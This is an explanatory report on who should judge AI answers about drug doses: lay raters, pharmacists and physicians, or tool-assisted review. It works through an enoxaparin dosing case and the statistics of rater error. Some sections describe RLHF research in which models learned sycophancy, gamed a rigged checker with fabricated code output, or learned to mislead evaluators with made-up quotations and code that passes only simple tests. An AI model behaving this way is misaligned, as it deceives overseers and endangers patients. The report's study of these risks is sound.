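# Who should judge AI answers about drug doses: lay raters, domain experts or tool-assisted review

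## What a judge of dosing answers has to detect

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, readily answer questions about drug doses, and someone has to judge whether the answers are right. Developers use these judgments as feedback while they train a model, and later to measure how often the finished model gets doses wrong. Hospitals, pharmacies and patients need them to approve or stop a particular answer before anyone acts on it. The judge may be a lay rater (a person without clinical training) or a domain expert (here a pharmacist, physician or clinical pharmacologist). Either can do tool-assisted review, which means judging the answer with the help of a program's warning, calculation or reference. A second language model can also grade the answers, as an AI judge.

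A wrong dose is hard to spot because it reads like a right one. The drug, units and tone are the same, and the error may be one wrong digit or a follow-up question missing from the answer. Some errors take more knowledge to detect than others, even when they concern the same patient.

### One patient, three wrong answers

An 82-year-old woman who weighs 80 kg is in hospital with a clot in a deep vein. She needs enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant, at the dose that treats clots, which is larger than the dose that prevents them. Her blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is high at 2.0 mg/dL.

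The official US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), has a usual treatment dose of 1 mg per kg of body weight every 12 hours, with 1.5 mg per kg once a day as an alternative for hospital inpatients. If the patient's creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min, the recommended dose drops to 1 mg per kg once a day. Creatinine clearance is the volume of blood that the kidneys free of creatinine each minute. Clinicians commonly estimate it with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, here in the form printed by the National Kidney Foundation:

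clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), × 0.85 for a woman

For this patient:

(140 − 82) × 80 / (72 × 2.0) × 0.85 ≈ 27 mL/min

She falls just below the cut-off, so the right answer is 80 mg once a day. Anyone who forgets the factor of 0.85 for women will get an estimate of 32, put her on the usual schedule and double her daily dose.

The reduction matters because the kidneys clear part of each dose. When they work poorly, the drug accumulates and the risk of bleeding rises, according to the review *Heparin Anticoagulant Therapy and Its Monitoring*. Twice-daily dosing seems to be worse for these patients. *Guidance for the practical management of the heparin anticoagulants* cites a study of patients with clearances below 50 mL/min in which repeated doses of 1 mg per kg twice daily led to higher peak drug activity than 1.5 mg per kg once daily. The Sanofi-Aventis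 label warns of major bleeds, some fatal.

If a model replies "800 mg once a day", it has used the right rule but misplaced the decimal point. To catch this, a judge must either know roughly how large a dose should be or calculate it from the label. The largest prefilled syringe holds 150 mg, so a nurse would need six of them to give 800 mg, and anyone who has handled the drug would notice the error. To someone who hasn't, 800 mg could look plausible because it is an ordinary dose of ibuprofen.

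Suppose instead that the model replies "80 mg every 12 hours". The multiplication is correct, and the schedule matches the label's main dosing paragraph, so a judge who checks the answer against that paragraph will pass it. Nothing in the answer points to the patient's kidney function. To flag it, the judge has to know that the kidneys clear enoxaparin, find the separate table for severe renal impairment, and work out from the age, weight, sex and creatinine given in the question that the table applies to her.

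The hardest case is when the user never mentions creatinine and the model gives the same reply, 80 mg every 12 hours, without asking about it. That dose is right for many patients. If this woman's creatinine were 1.0, her clearance would be about 55 mL/min and the usual schedule would suit her. No sentence in the answer is false, so the only fault is the missing question. Only a judge who already knows that the dose depends on kidney function will notice that the model should have asked, and a judge whose answer key lists "80 mg twice daily" will mark the reply correct. Comparing the dose with a written source (a matching check) is enough to catch the 800 mg answer, but catching the kidney errors requires an appropriateness check, a clinical decision about whether the drug and dose suit this patient.

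Human prescribers also fail to adjust doses for poor kidney function. *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment* (2019), from the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, describes a study of 80 general practices and eight drugs. The prescribed dose was too high for the patient's kidney function in up to 40% of people aged 65 and over, and in up to 80% of those aged 85 and over.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

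Three rates describe any judge's task. The detection rate, which medical statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the judge flags. The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong before anyone checks them, and it depends on the model and the questions, not on the judge.

Take, purely for illustration, a model that gets 1 dosing answer in 200 wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, 5 are wrong. A judge who approves everything without reading is right about the other 995 and so is 99.5% accurate, with a detection rate of zero. Now take a careful judge who catches 4 of the 5 errors and also flags 40 of the correct answers:

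| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Correct answers | 40 | 955 | 995 |
| Total | 44 | 956 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is about 4%, but accuracy is only 95.9%, well below that of the judge who read nothing. When errors are rare, accuracy mostly measures how readily a judge says yes, so it is close to useless for choosing one.

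The base rate also affects how likely a flag is to be right. In the table, 4 of 44 flags, or 1 in 11, point to a real error. If 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the same judge, with the same skill, would raise about 160 true flags and 32 false ones, so five in six would be right. Questions about frail patients and drugs that the kidneys clear could easily produce such a batch, if models err there as prescribers do.

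A detection rate is an average over the errors in the test. A judge who catches every tenfold dosing error but never notices when an answer omits a dose reduction for poor kidney function would detect 80% of the errors in a test with four tenfold errors and one omitted reduction, but only 20% if those numbers were swapped. A detection rate for "dosing errors" in general therefore means little unless the researchers also report which errors they used. Rare errors also make the rate hard to measure on real answers. If 1 answer in 200 is wrong, 10,000 answers will contain only about 50 errors, which is a good reason to plant errors in the test set.

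### Why each use tolerates different errors

In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model produces many answers, a judge scores each one, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. When the judge scores an answer wrongly, the model learns the wrong thing. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) counts human labels among the sources of such errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty judges and checking programs and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

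Random errors mostly slow learning. In the simplest mathematical model, they shrink the training signal by a factor equal to the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. The careful judge in the table keeps about 76% of the signal, while a judge who approves everything or flags answers by coin toss keeps none. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on programming exercises by inverting the scores of randomly chosen groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score after clean training, although the uncertainty at 20% ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the score fell substantially. The experiment drew new random errors each time, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge consistently misses the same kind of mistake.

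In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker rigged to make consistent errors. When it rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as good as before. Consistently approving wrong answers did far more harm. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", training stalled at a mediocre level. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report that its share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

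None of these experiments involved drug doses, but the parallel is fairly direct. Raters who never consider kidney function will approve every answer that ignores it, so a model trained on their feedback gains nothing by asking for a creatinine level. The "Certainly" result is probably the closer match, because leaving out that question does not spoil the rest of the answer. For training, a pharmacist who occasionally rejects a good answer by mistake is therefore much less of a problem than a panel that misses the same error every time.

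Measurement has other requirements. The usual practice is to report the share of answers that the judge passed, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show why this misleads. A judge who passes everything gives every model a score of 100%. In general,

share flagged = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

The careful judge flags 4.4% of answers when only 0.5% are wrong, so the model looks almost nine times worse than it is. Someone who knows the judge's error rates can undo the distortion by solving for the base rate:

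base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the numbers from the table, this is (4.4 − 4.02) / (80 − 4.02), or 0.5%, as it should be. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to judges who pick the better of two answers.

A judge who makes many errors can therefore still be used to measure how often answers are wrong, provided that the judge's error rates are known. When wrong answers are rare, those rates must be known precisely. If the false alarm rate is taken to be 3% instead of 4%, the formula gives a base rate of 1.8%, more than three times the true figure. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a set of answers that people have also marked. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 of these answers to narrow the result to a range of 10 percentage points, which is far too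 wide to detect an error rate of half a percent. The judge's error rates can also change. Gupta and Joshi cite an AI judge whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model it graded became stronger. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, since a judge with the same error rates for both will still tend to rank them correctly. But a judge who cannot detect kidney errors will overrate whichever model makes more of them.

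A judge that detects 80% of wrong answers may be good enough for measurement, where the average can be corrected for the misses. That correction doesn't help when the task is to approve a single answer, because one wrong answer in five still gets through and nobody can tell afterwards which ones. A false alarm on the 82-year-old's prescription takes up some of a pharmacist's time and may delay an injection she needs, while a missed 800 mg could kill her. It therefore makes sense to accept many false alarms for a higher detection rate, at least until there are so many that people stop reading them. A verdict of "wrong" is enough for training a model or counting errors, but approval requires more, because the ward needs to know what to give her instead.

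### Agreement, and what counts as correct

Developers often have no independent record of which answers are right and instead report inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters give the same judgement. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which two raters agree, but rare errors inflate it. If two raters each flag 10 of 1,000 answers and 5 of those are the same, they agree on 99% of the answers, but two raters flagging at random at that rate would agree on about 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

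Even a perfect kappa does not show that the raters are right. Suppose that, of ten answers, five are correct, two contain a tenfold slip and three prescribe the twice-daily schedule for a patient with failing kidneys. Two raters who don't know the kidney rule both flag the slips and approve the other eight answers. Their kappa is 1, but they have missed three of the five errors. Adding raters with the same gap in their knowledge would make the result look more reliable without catching those errors. AI judges have this problem too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

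Testers find out whether a judge is right by comparing the judge's verdicts with a reference standard, the judgement they treat as correct. Studies of medical tests work this way, as *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* describes, and the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* sets out the calculations for accuracy and for agreement in separate appendices. But a reference standard can be poor. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, criticises studies whose reference standard is the consensus of experts who looked at the same image as the software. It mentions a reference label with a sensitivity of only 0.27 when compared with examination of tissue under a microscope.

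One such dispute, central to dosing, is over which equation to use to estimate kidney function. The MHRA tells prescribers to use Cockcroft-Gault for patients aged 75 and over. The US National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* recommends replacing it with newer equations that estimate the kidneys' filtration rate. It objects that the formula came from 249 white men, that the adjustment for women was estimated rather than measured, and that laboratories now measure creatinine differently. The US kidney institute, NIDDK, reports in *Determining Drug Dosing in Adults with Chronic Kidney Disease* that the FDA favours no single equation. NIDDK adds that the choice makes little difference to the dose for most patients, but advises more care when the estimate is close to a cut-off.

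The choice of formula doesn't affect whether the 82-year-old woman falls below 30, since the 2021 CKD-EPI equation puts her at about 24. It can matter for other patients. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Calculating kidney function* describes an 80-year-old man of 60 kg for whom Cockcroft-Gault gives 37 and CKD-EPI gives 53. For a drug with a cut-off at 50, two competent pharmacists could mark the same answer differently without either making a mistake. The testers' choice of formula for the answer key would then determine which pharmacist was counted as raising a false alarm or missing an error.

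## What lay raters can and cannot judge

Most people without clinical training have no reason to know that kidney function matters when choosing a drug dose, whereas two pharmacists who disagree about a kidney formula both know that it does. Yet developers collect many of their ratings from the general public. The most direct test of how well lay people spot bad medical answers is now dated. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used answers from GPT-3, which is many generations behind today's models, wrote about 40 words at a time and was often wrong. The results are therefore weak evidence about current AI, but they are still useful for understanding how lay readers judge medical answers.

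### How many bad answers they notice

The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer health queries, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes" worth 3 points, "maybe" 2 and "no" 1. Answers with at least 10 of 12 points counted as high accuracy, and the rest as low. By this measure, 44% of GPT-3's answers had low accuracy. The researchers then picked 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' answers, and ran three experiments with about 100 online participants each. Every participant read ten questions, each with one answer.

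In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, 96 participants who did not know the source said whether each answer was valid. They accepted 95% of the AI answers that physicians had rated high-accuracy, 87% of those rated low-accuracy and 81% of the doctors' answers. If "not valid" counts as a flag and the physicians' ratings are the reference standard, lay raters have a detection rate of 13% and a false alarm rate of 5% on the AI answers.

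The physicians' scoring makes the 13% hard to interpret. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" gets 9 points and falls in the low-accuracy group, although no physician called it wrong. Participants who accepted such an answer had not clearly missed an error, and they may do better with answers that are plainly false. The physicians also rated completeness separately, so they could mark an answer accurate even if it left something out. A reply that gave the usual enoxaparin dose without asking about creatinine could have been placed in the high-accuracy group, and a participant who objected to it would have been counted as raising a false alarm. Only one of the six topic areas was medication and treatment, so the study can't provide a detection rate for dosing errors.

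Ease of reading may explain some of the verdicts. Participants rated their understanding at 4.58 out of 5 for high-accuracy AI answers, 4.48 for low-accuracy ones and 3.97 for the doctors' answers, which is the same order as the acceptance rates. The doctors' answers printed in the paper often have clipped sentences and typing errors. However, word counts and a standard readability score did not differ significantly between the groups, so if style was the cause, it was some feature that those measures don't capture.

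The third experiment added a label naming the author as a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when the label credited a doctor, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in low-accuracy ones. (Physicians in the same study also rated AI answers differently when they knew the source.)

### Whether more raters help

An obvious remedy for a weak rater is to hire several and combine their votes. Suppose that five lay raters judge each answer independently, each with a detection rate of 13% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The chance that at least one of them flags a bad answer is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. The other rules follow from the same arithmetic:

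| Rule | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 13% | 5% |
| Majority (at least 3 of 5) | 2% | 0.1% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 13% | 2% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 50% | 23% |

A majority vote is worse at finding errors than a single rater because most raters think a bad answer is fine. Rejecting an answer whenever any rater flags it catches half of the bad answers but also rejects nearly a quarter of the good ones. If 1 answer in 200 is wrong, that rule rejects about 228 of every 1,000 answers, only two or three of which are wrong.

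In theory, a developer with enough raters could use a better rule and get good judgments from the group, even if each rater is a very weak judge. Out of 100 raters, about 13 would flag a typical bad answer and about 5 would flag a typical good one. A developer who rejected every answer with nine or more flags would catch about 92% of the bad answers and wrongly reject only 6% of the good ones.

The calculation assumes that every bad answer is equally easy to spot. Suppose instead that one bad answer in ten is so strange that 85% of raters flag it. The other nine look ordinary, and 5% of raters flag each of them, the same share that flag a good answer. The average detection rate is still 13%, but the 100 raters together catch the strange answer and very few of the others, for a combined detection rate of about 16%. That is hardly better than one rater, because raters flag the nine ordinary-looking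 errors no more often than they flag correct answers.

The averages that Shekar and colleagues report are consistent with either picture, but dosing errors probably resemble the second. A few lay raters might question an 800 mg dose of enoxaparin, perhaps because a relative has used the drug. A twice-daily schedule for a patient with failing kidneys would not look wrong to someone who doesn't know the dosing rule, and additional lay raters are no more likely to know it than the first.

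### Ratings of newer models

Current models write longer and smoother answers than GPT-3 did, and lay raters like them. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, published in December 2025, a large online sample rated replies to patients' questions on a public forum and scored chatbot replies above physicians' replies for quality, empathy and trust. The chatbot replies also contained more praise for seeking help, more signs of listening and more structure, and they seemed less hurried. Patients may well value these qualities, but none of them depends on whether the dose is right. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, higher empathy ratings have sometimes accompanied less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

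In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and lay people to rate the same AI answers. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 questions from an online medical forum. Five physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while ten lay participants rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and least harmful. The lay participants rated all three models favourably and gave them similar ratings.

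This evidence is thin. The lay participants were all students or graduates, with an average age of about 25, and they did not rate accuracy, so the study doesn't show how often lay raters detect errors. The answers also contained few gross errors, since the physicians flagged invented facts in less than 1% of their ratings. The study does suggest that a developer choosing between these models would have learned little from the lay scores, even those for trust, which one might hope would be lower for worse answers.

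The amount of detail in a modern AI answer may be part of the reason. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI changed people's political views more than champion debaters did, and raised more for charity than professional canvassers. The advantage over the debaters disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

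### Why some rating errors wash out in training

Developers seldom feed lay ratings directly to a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula for the prediction, called the Bradley-Terry model, is

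probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If raters choose equally often between two answers, the scores are equal. The more lopsided the choice, the wider the gap between them.

Suppose attentive raters prefer the correct answer 90% of the time, but 30% of recorded choices are reversed at random, perhaps because someone clicked the wrong button. The correct answer then wins 66% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). The gap in scores shrinks, but with enough comparisons the reward model will still reliably learn to score the correct answer higher.

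In experiments, reward models stayed fairly accurate even when many of their training labels were corrupted. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reversed 30% of the choices in four public datasets and trained four reward models on each. The sixteen combinations kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and all but two kept at least 88%. The models' confidence in which answer was better fell, but their choices seldom changed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted a growing share of the labels at random. Accuracy on one benchmark was 80% with a quarter of the labels corrupted and 72% with three quarters, and it fell to about chance only when all of them were random. Scores on reasoning and difficult conversations dropped more than those on safety.

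Real rating errors are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous questions, and it estimates that 39% of the choices in one widely used dataset are unreliable. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that real-world errors are often systematic. A dataset can therefore have a tolerable error rate overall and still be mostly wrong about dosing in kidney failure.

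In the simplest model, even purely random errors at the rates Shekar and colleagues measured would shrink the training signal to 8% of its full strength, compared with 76% for the careful judge in the earlier example.

### Why a shared preference grows

More data does not help when raters share a bias. Suppose one reply to a question about enoxaparin confidently gives the usual dose, while another first asks for a creatinine level, and raters prefer the confident reply in 60% of comparisons because it is quicker and sounds surer. Adding a thousand raters with the same taste would only make the 60% estimate more precise. The reward model would correctly learn this preference and score the confident reply about 0.41 higher.

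Training then enlarges this modest preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the process mathematically. In the idealised version of RLHF that they study,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. If the model originally gave the two replies equally often, it will give the confident one 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. A preference held by three raters in five has become the model's almost invariable habit.

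Something similar happens without further training if the developer has the model write several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. With four attempts, the developer keeps the confident reply unless all four ask about creatinine, so it appears about 94% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but their main theorem covers any trait of an answer. Training makes a trait more common if it goes together with higher scores among the answers that the model already produces. In the weakest form of training, agreement increases if answers that agree with a false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. In their computational experiments, such gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration. The same could happen with dosing if a user mistakenly writes "I take this twice a day,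 don't I?" and a rater finds the reply "yes" more pleasant than a correction.

Much evidence suggests that raters do share biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which raters tended to favor longer answers and sycophantic ones, and one in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win even when the information is about equally good. Reward models can also exaggerate the preferences they learn. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that isolated such features of style, and the models' choices conflicted with those of most human raters in 39% of cases.

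### Models trained to win approval

If raters reward what sounds right, a model could in principle learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their main task, the model read a question about a long story, chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. Paid evaluators then had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide which answer was correct. The evaluators were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or students.

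The researchers trained the model in two ways, once with a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments and once with one based on the public's general preferences between chatbots. In both cases the evaluators approved more answers after training, although the model was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they caught fell from 59% to 35% with the first reward model and from 53% to 30% with the second. A programming task, with computer science and engineering students as evaluators, gave a similar result. The trained models had learned to make up or select quotations to support wrong answers, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

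Later work has undermined much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the software had cut the stories so short during training that, by their estimate, the model could not have worked out the answers to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but not check it. When they repeated the experiment, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

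Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full text of the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. Wen and colleagues defended the restricted information as a realistic imitation of hurried human judges. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper had not mentioned it. They still consider the general risk plausible and say that user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

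The original result is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but its faulty set-up still resembles lay raters judging a dose. A reward model without the story is much like a rater who has never heard of the kidney rule, and the model with a truncated story is like a chatbot whose user hasn't mentioned creatinine. The comparison has limits. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the model did not trade correctness for reward. Training with judges who cannot check an answer may therefore fail to make a model better at the task, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model to deceive them.

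### Where lay raters are the authority

A correct dose that the patient misreads is still a dosing error. An expert such as a pharmacist can only predict how patients will understand an answer, so lay readers' own interpretations are the reference standard for comprehension.

Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies of this kind of judgement, none of them a randomised trial. In one, patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.2 to 8.0 out of 10 when GPT-4 simplified their pathology reports. The review also found that AI replies were sometimes harder to read for people with low literacy. A panel of pharmacists or graduates could easily miss that problem. To catch it, raters need to resemble the eventual readers, but the participants in most online studies do not. In the study by Shekar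 and colleagues, most were between 18 and 49, so they poorly represent elderly patients.

Lay raters can also report what they would do next. Shekar and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they were the patient and rate how likely they were to follow the advice. The averages were 4.00 out of 5 for high-accuracy AI answers, 3.85 for low-accuracy ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers, with no significant differences. Participants also tended to say they would look for further information, averaging 3.88 after low-accuracy answers and 3.65 after high-accuracy ones, which was not a significant difference either. These ratings are useful to developers in a way that the validity verdicts are not, because they suggest that people would be about as ready to follow a low-accuracy answer as a high-accuracy one, and not much more inclined to check it. However, the participants were not ill and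 reported only what they intended to do.

Participants in that study said they understood good and bad AI answers about equally well, so a clarity rating mostly records whether the text feels clear. Asking raters to write down what they would take, how much and when reveals more. If the answer says "80 mg once a day" and a reader writes "one injection in the morning and one at night", the wording has failed, even if the reader thought it was clear. A pharmacist who already knows the schedule might not notice the problem.

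Lay raters can also judge whether an answer addresses the person's concerns. Someone who is afraid of injecting herself may skip doses, so an answer that gives the right dose but ignores her fear is inadequate. The warmth that raters reward in chatbot replies therefore has some medical value, as long as nobody mistakes it for evidence that the dose is right.

In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay participants to understand. If a developer asks lay raters only for an overall score, a short, clear answer may score higher than one that includes a warning about kidney function, and the developer won't be able to tell whether training is rewarding the plain language or the missing warning.

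## How well domain experts find errors, and why they disagree

A domain expert ought to notice when an answer leaves out a kidney warning, an omission that a lay rater would miss. It is hard to establish how reliably experts do this, because researchers usually treat experts' verdicts as the reference standard and seldom test them. A study from Hannover Medical School in Germany is useful because three clinicians with very different amounts of experience judged the same answers about drugs.

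### Three clinicians and 70 drug questions

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 consecutive questions that clinicians had sent to the school's drug information centre in 2023. All but two concerned a particular patient, and 21 involved choosing or adjusting a dose. The centre's staff had already answered all 70, and a senior physician had approved each reply. The researchers put the questions, in the original German, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. That model is obsolete, so its error rate means little today, but the evaluators' behaviour is still informative.

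Each evaluator read the question and both answers, which were unlabeled and in random order. They said which answer was better and whether either contained factual errors.

| Evaluator | Chatbot answers flagged as wrong | Physicians' answers flagged as wrong | Times the physicians' answer was preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, 1 year of experience | 32 of 70 (46%) | 4 of 70 (6%) | 69 of 70 |
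| Resident, 4 years | 23 of 70 (33%) | 5 of 70 (7%) | 68 of 70 |
| Clinical pharmacologist, 23 years | 39 of 70 (56%) | 12 of 70 (17%) | 70 of 70 |

The specialist flagged the most answers of both kinds, which Krichevsky and colleagues attribute to expertise. But the resident with four years' experience flagged fewer chatbot answers than the beginner, and the study had only one person at each level, so it can't separate experience from personal strictness. It also has no independent record of which answers were wrong. If the specialist was right about every answer, the four-year resident missed at least 16 of the 39 faulty chatbot answers, a detection rate of 59% at best. If the specialist was too strict, some of those 16 answers were correct and the resident's detection rate was higher.

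The evaluators may also have defined errors differently. Their comments show that they sometimes counted an omission as wrong information. Two other investigators picked out the most clinically serious mistakes, and those in the physicians' answers were all omissions. One reply, for example, did not address the increased risk of bleeding from taking aspirin with tinzaparin, an anticoagulant closely related to enoxaparin. ChatGPT's worst mistakes were false statements, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. Most clinicians would call the insulin statement an error, but the missing bleeding warning is an omission, like the missing question about creatinine, and an evaluator asked only to look for "factually wrong information" could reasonably let it pass.

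### Agreement on the better answer

Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.94 on which answer was better but only 0.49 on whether an answer contained an error. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it can also handle more than two raters.

For a developer collecting preference labels, 0.94 would be a very good result. The labels would contain almost no random noise, and a reward model would quickly learn to score the physicians' answers higher. But the specialist, who preferred the physicians' answer every time, also found wrong information in 12 of those answers. Training on those preferences would reward the 12 answers along with their mistakes, because a preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative.

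The comparison was also easy, because it was between an early chatbot and a specialist service. In RLHF, both answers often come from the same model, and the only medical difference between them may be that one mentions kidney function. A rater who overlooks that difference will choose for some other reason, perhaps style, and the Hannover evaluators' agreement on quality of language was slightly worse than chance (alpha −0.16). Agreement on close pairs could therefore be far below 0.94, although the study did not test any. Asking experts whether and where an answer contains an error gives the developer messier data than asking which answer is better, but only the question about errors could have exposed the faults in those 12 answers.

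Other groups of experts have agreed better about correctness. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marking AI answers agreed 84% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts used a rubric, a written list of criteria, to score prescriptions from AI models and doctors. The reliability of their dosage scores was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure describes the average of all five experts, however. The standard conversion to a single expert is

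reliability of one rater = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

where R is the reliability of the average and k the number of raters. With R = 0.90 and k = 5, one expert's dosage score has a reliability of about 0.65. For instructions on how to take the medicine, the panel's 0.75 shrinks to 0.37. A developer who reads about a reliable panel and then hires one of its members will get much less consistent scores.

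### When the expert recognises the AI

The Hannover researchers removed phrases that revealed the chatbot, but the three evaluators still identified its answers in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases. Length alone was a strong clue, since the median chatbot answer had 186 words and the median physician's answer 77. An evaluator who preferred human answers regardless of quality would have recorded almost the same preferences. All three evaluators were authors of the paper. The gap in quality was probably real, given mistakes like the one about insulin, but the study can't show how much of the measured gap came from the evaluators knowing the source.

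Shekar and colleagues examined how knowing the source of an answer affects physicians' ratings. Three of the four physicians who had rated the study's GPT-3 answers also rated doctors' answers to the same questions, knowing which were which. Six other physicians from the same institutions rated the same material without being told the source. These six found no significant difference between the AI's and the doctors' answers in accuracy, strength or completeness. The three who knew the source rated the AI answers significantly lower on all three measures.

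The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign physicians to the two groups at random and both groups were tiny. General strictness can't explain the result, since a strict physician would mark down both kinds of answer. But the three physicians who knew the source may have had another preference, such as for blunt answers, that would have led them to favour the doctors' answers even without labels.

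If the label did lower the ratings, the study's 13% detection rate for lay people may also be too low. The physicians who sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy knew that an AI had written them, so they may have put some acceptable answers in the low group.

Experts' bias against AI answers matters most to developers when they are counting errors, because a suspicious expert's extra flags make the model look worse than it is. The bias largely cancels out when experts compare two AI answers.

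### Why physicians split on the same answer

HealthBench is a large collection of health conversations in which physicians check AI answers against written criteria. It has enough verdicts to show where disagreement arises. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, each a yes or no on whether one answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of answer-criterion pairs. Because 77% of verdicts were "yes", physicians voting at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of pairs, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.36.

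The researchers then divided the variation in the verdicts into three parts. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4%, because most physicians were about equally strict. Their pass rates typically differed from the average by 7 percentage points, and dropping the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Everything specific to the case accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

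Some of the 81.8% reflects differences in quality rather than disagreement, since some answers met a criterion, others did not, and the physicians often agreed about which. A rough calculation from the disagreement rate suggests that disagreement between physicians accounts for about 60% of all the variation, so a little over 20 of the 81.8 percentage points are differences on which they agreed. The rest could come from physicians interpreting the same answer differently, or from one physician judging differently on different days. The data can't separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice.

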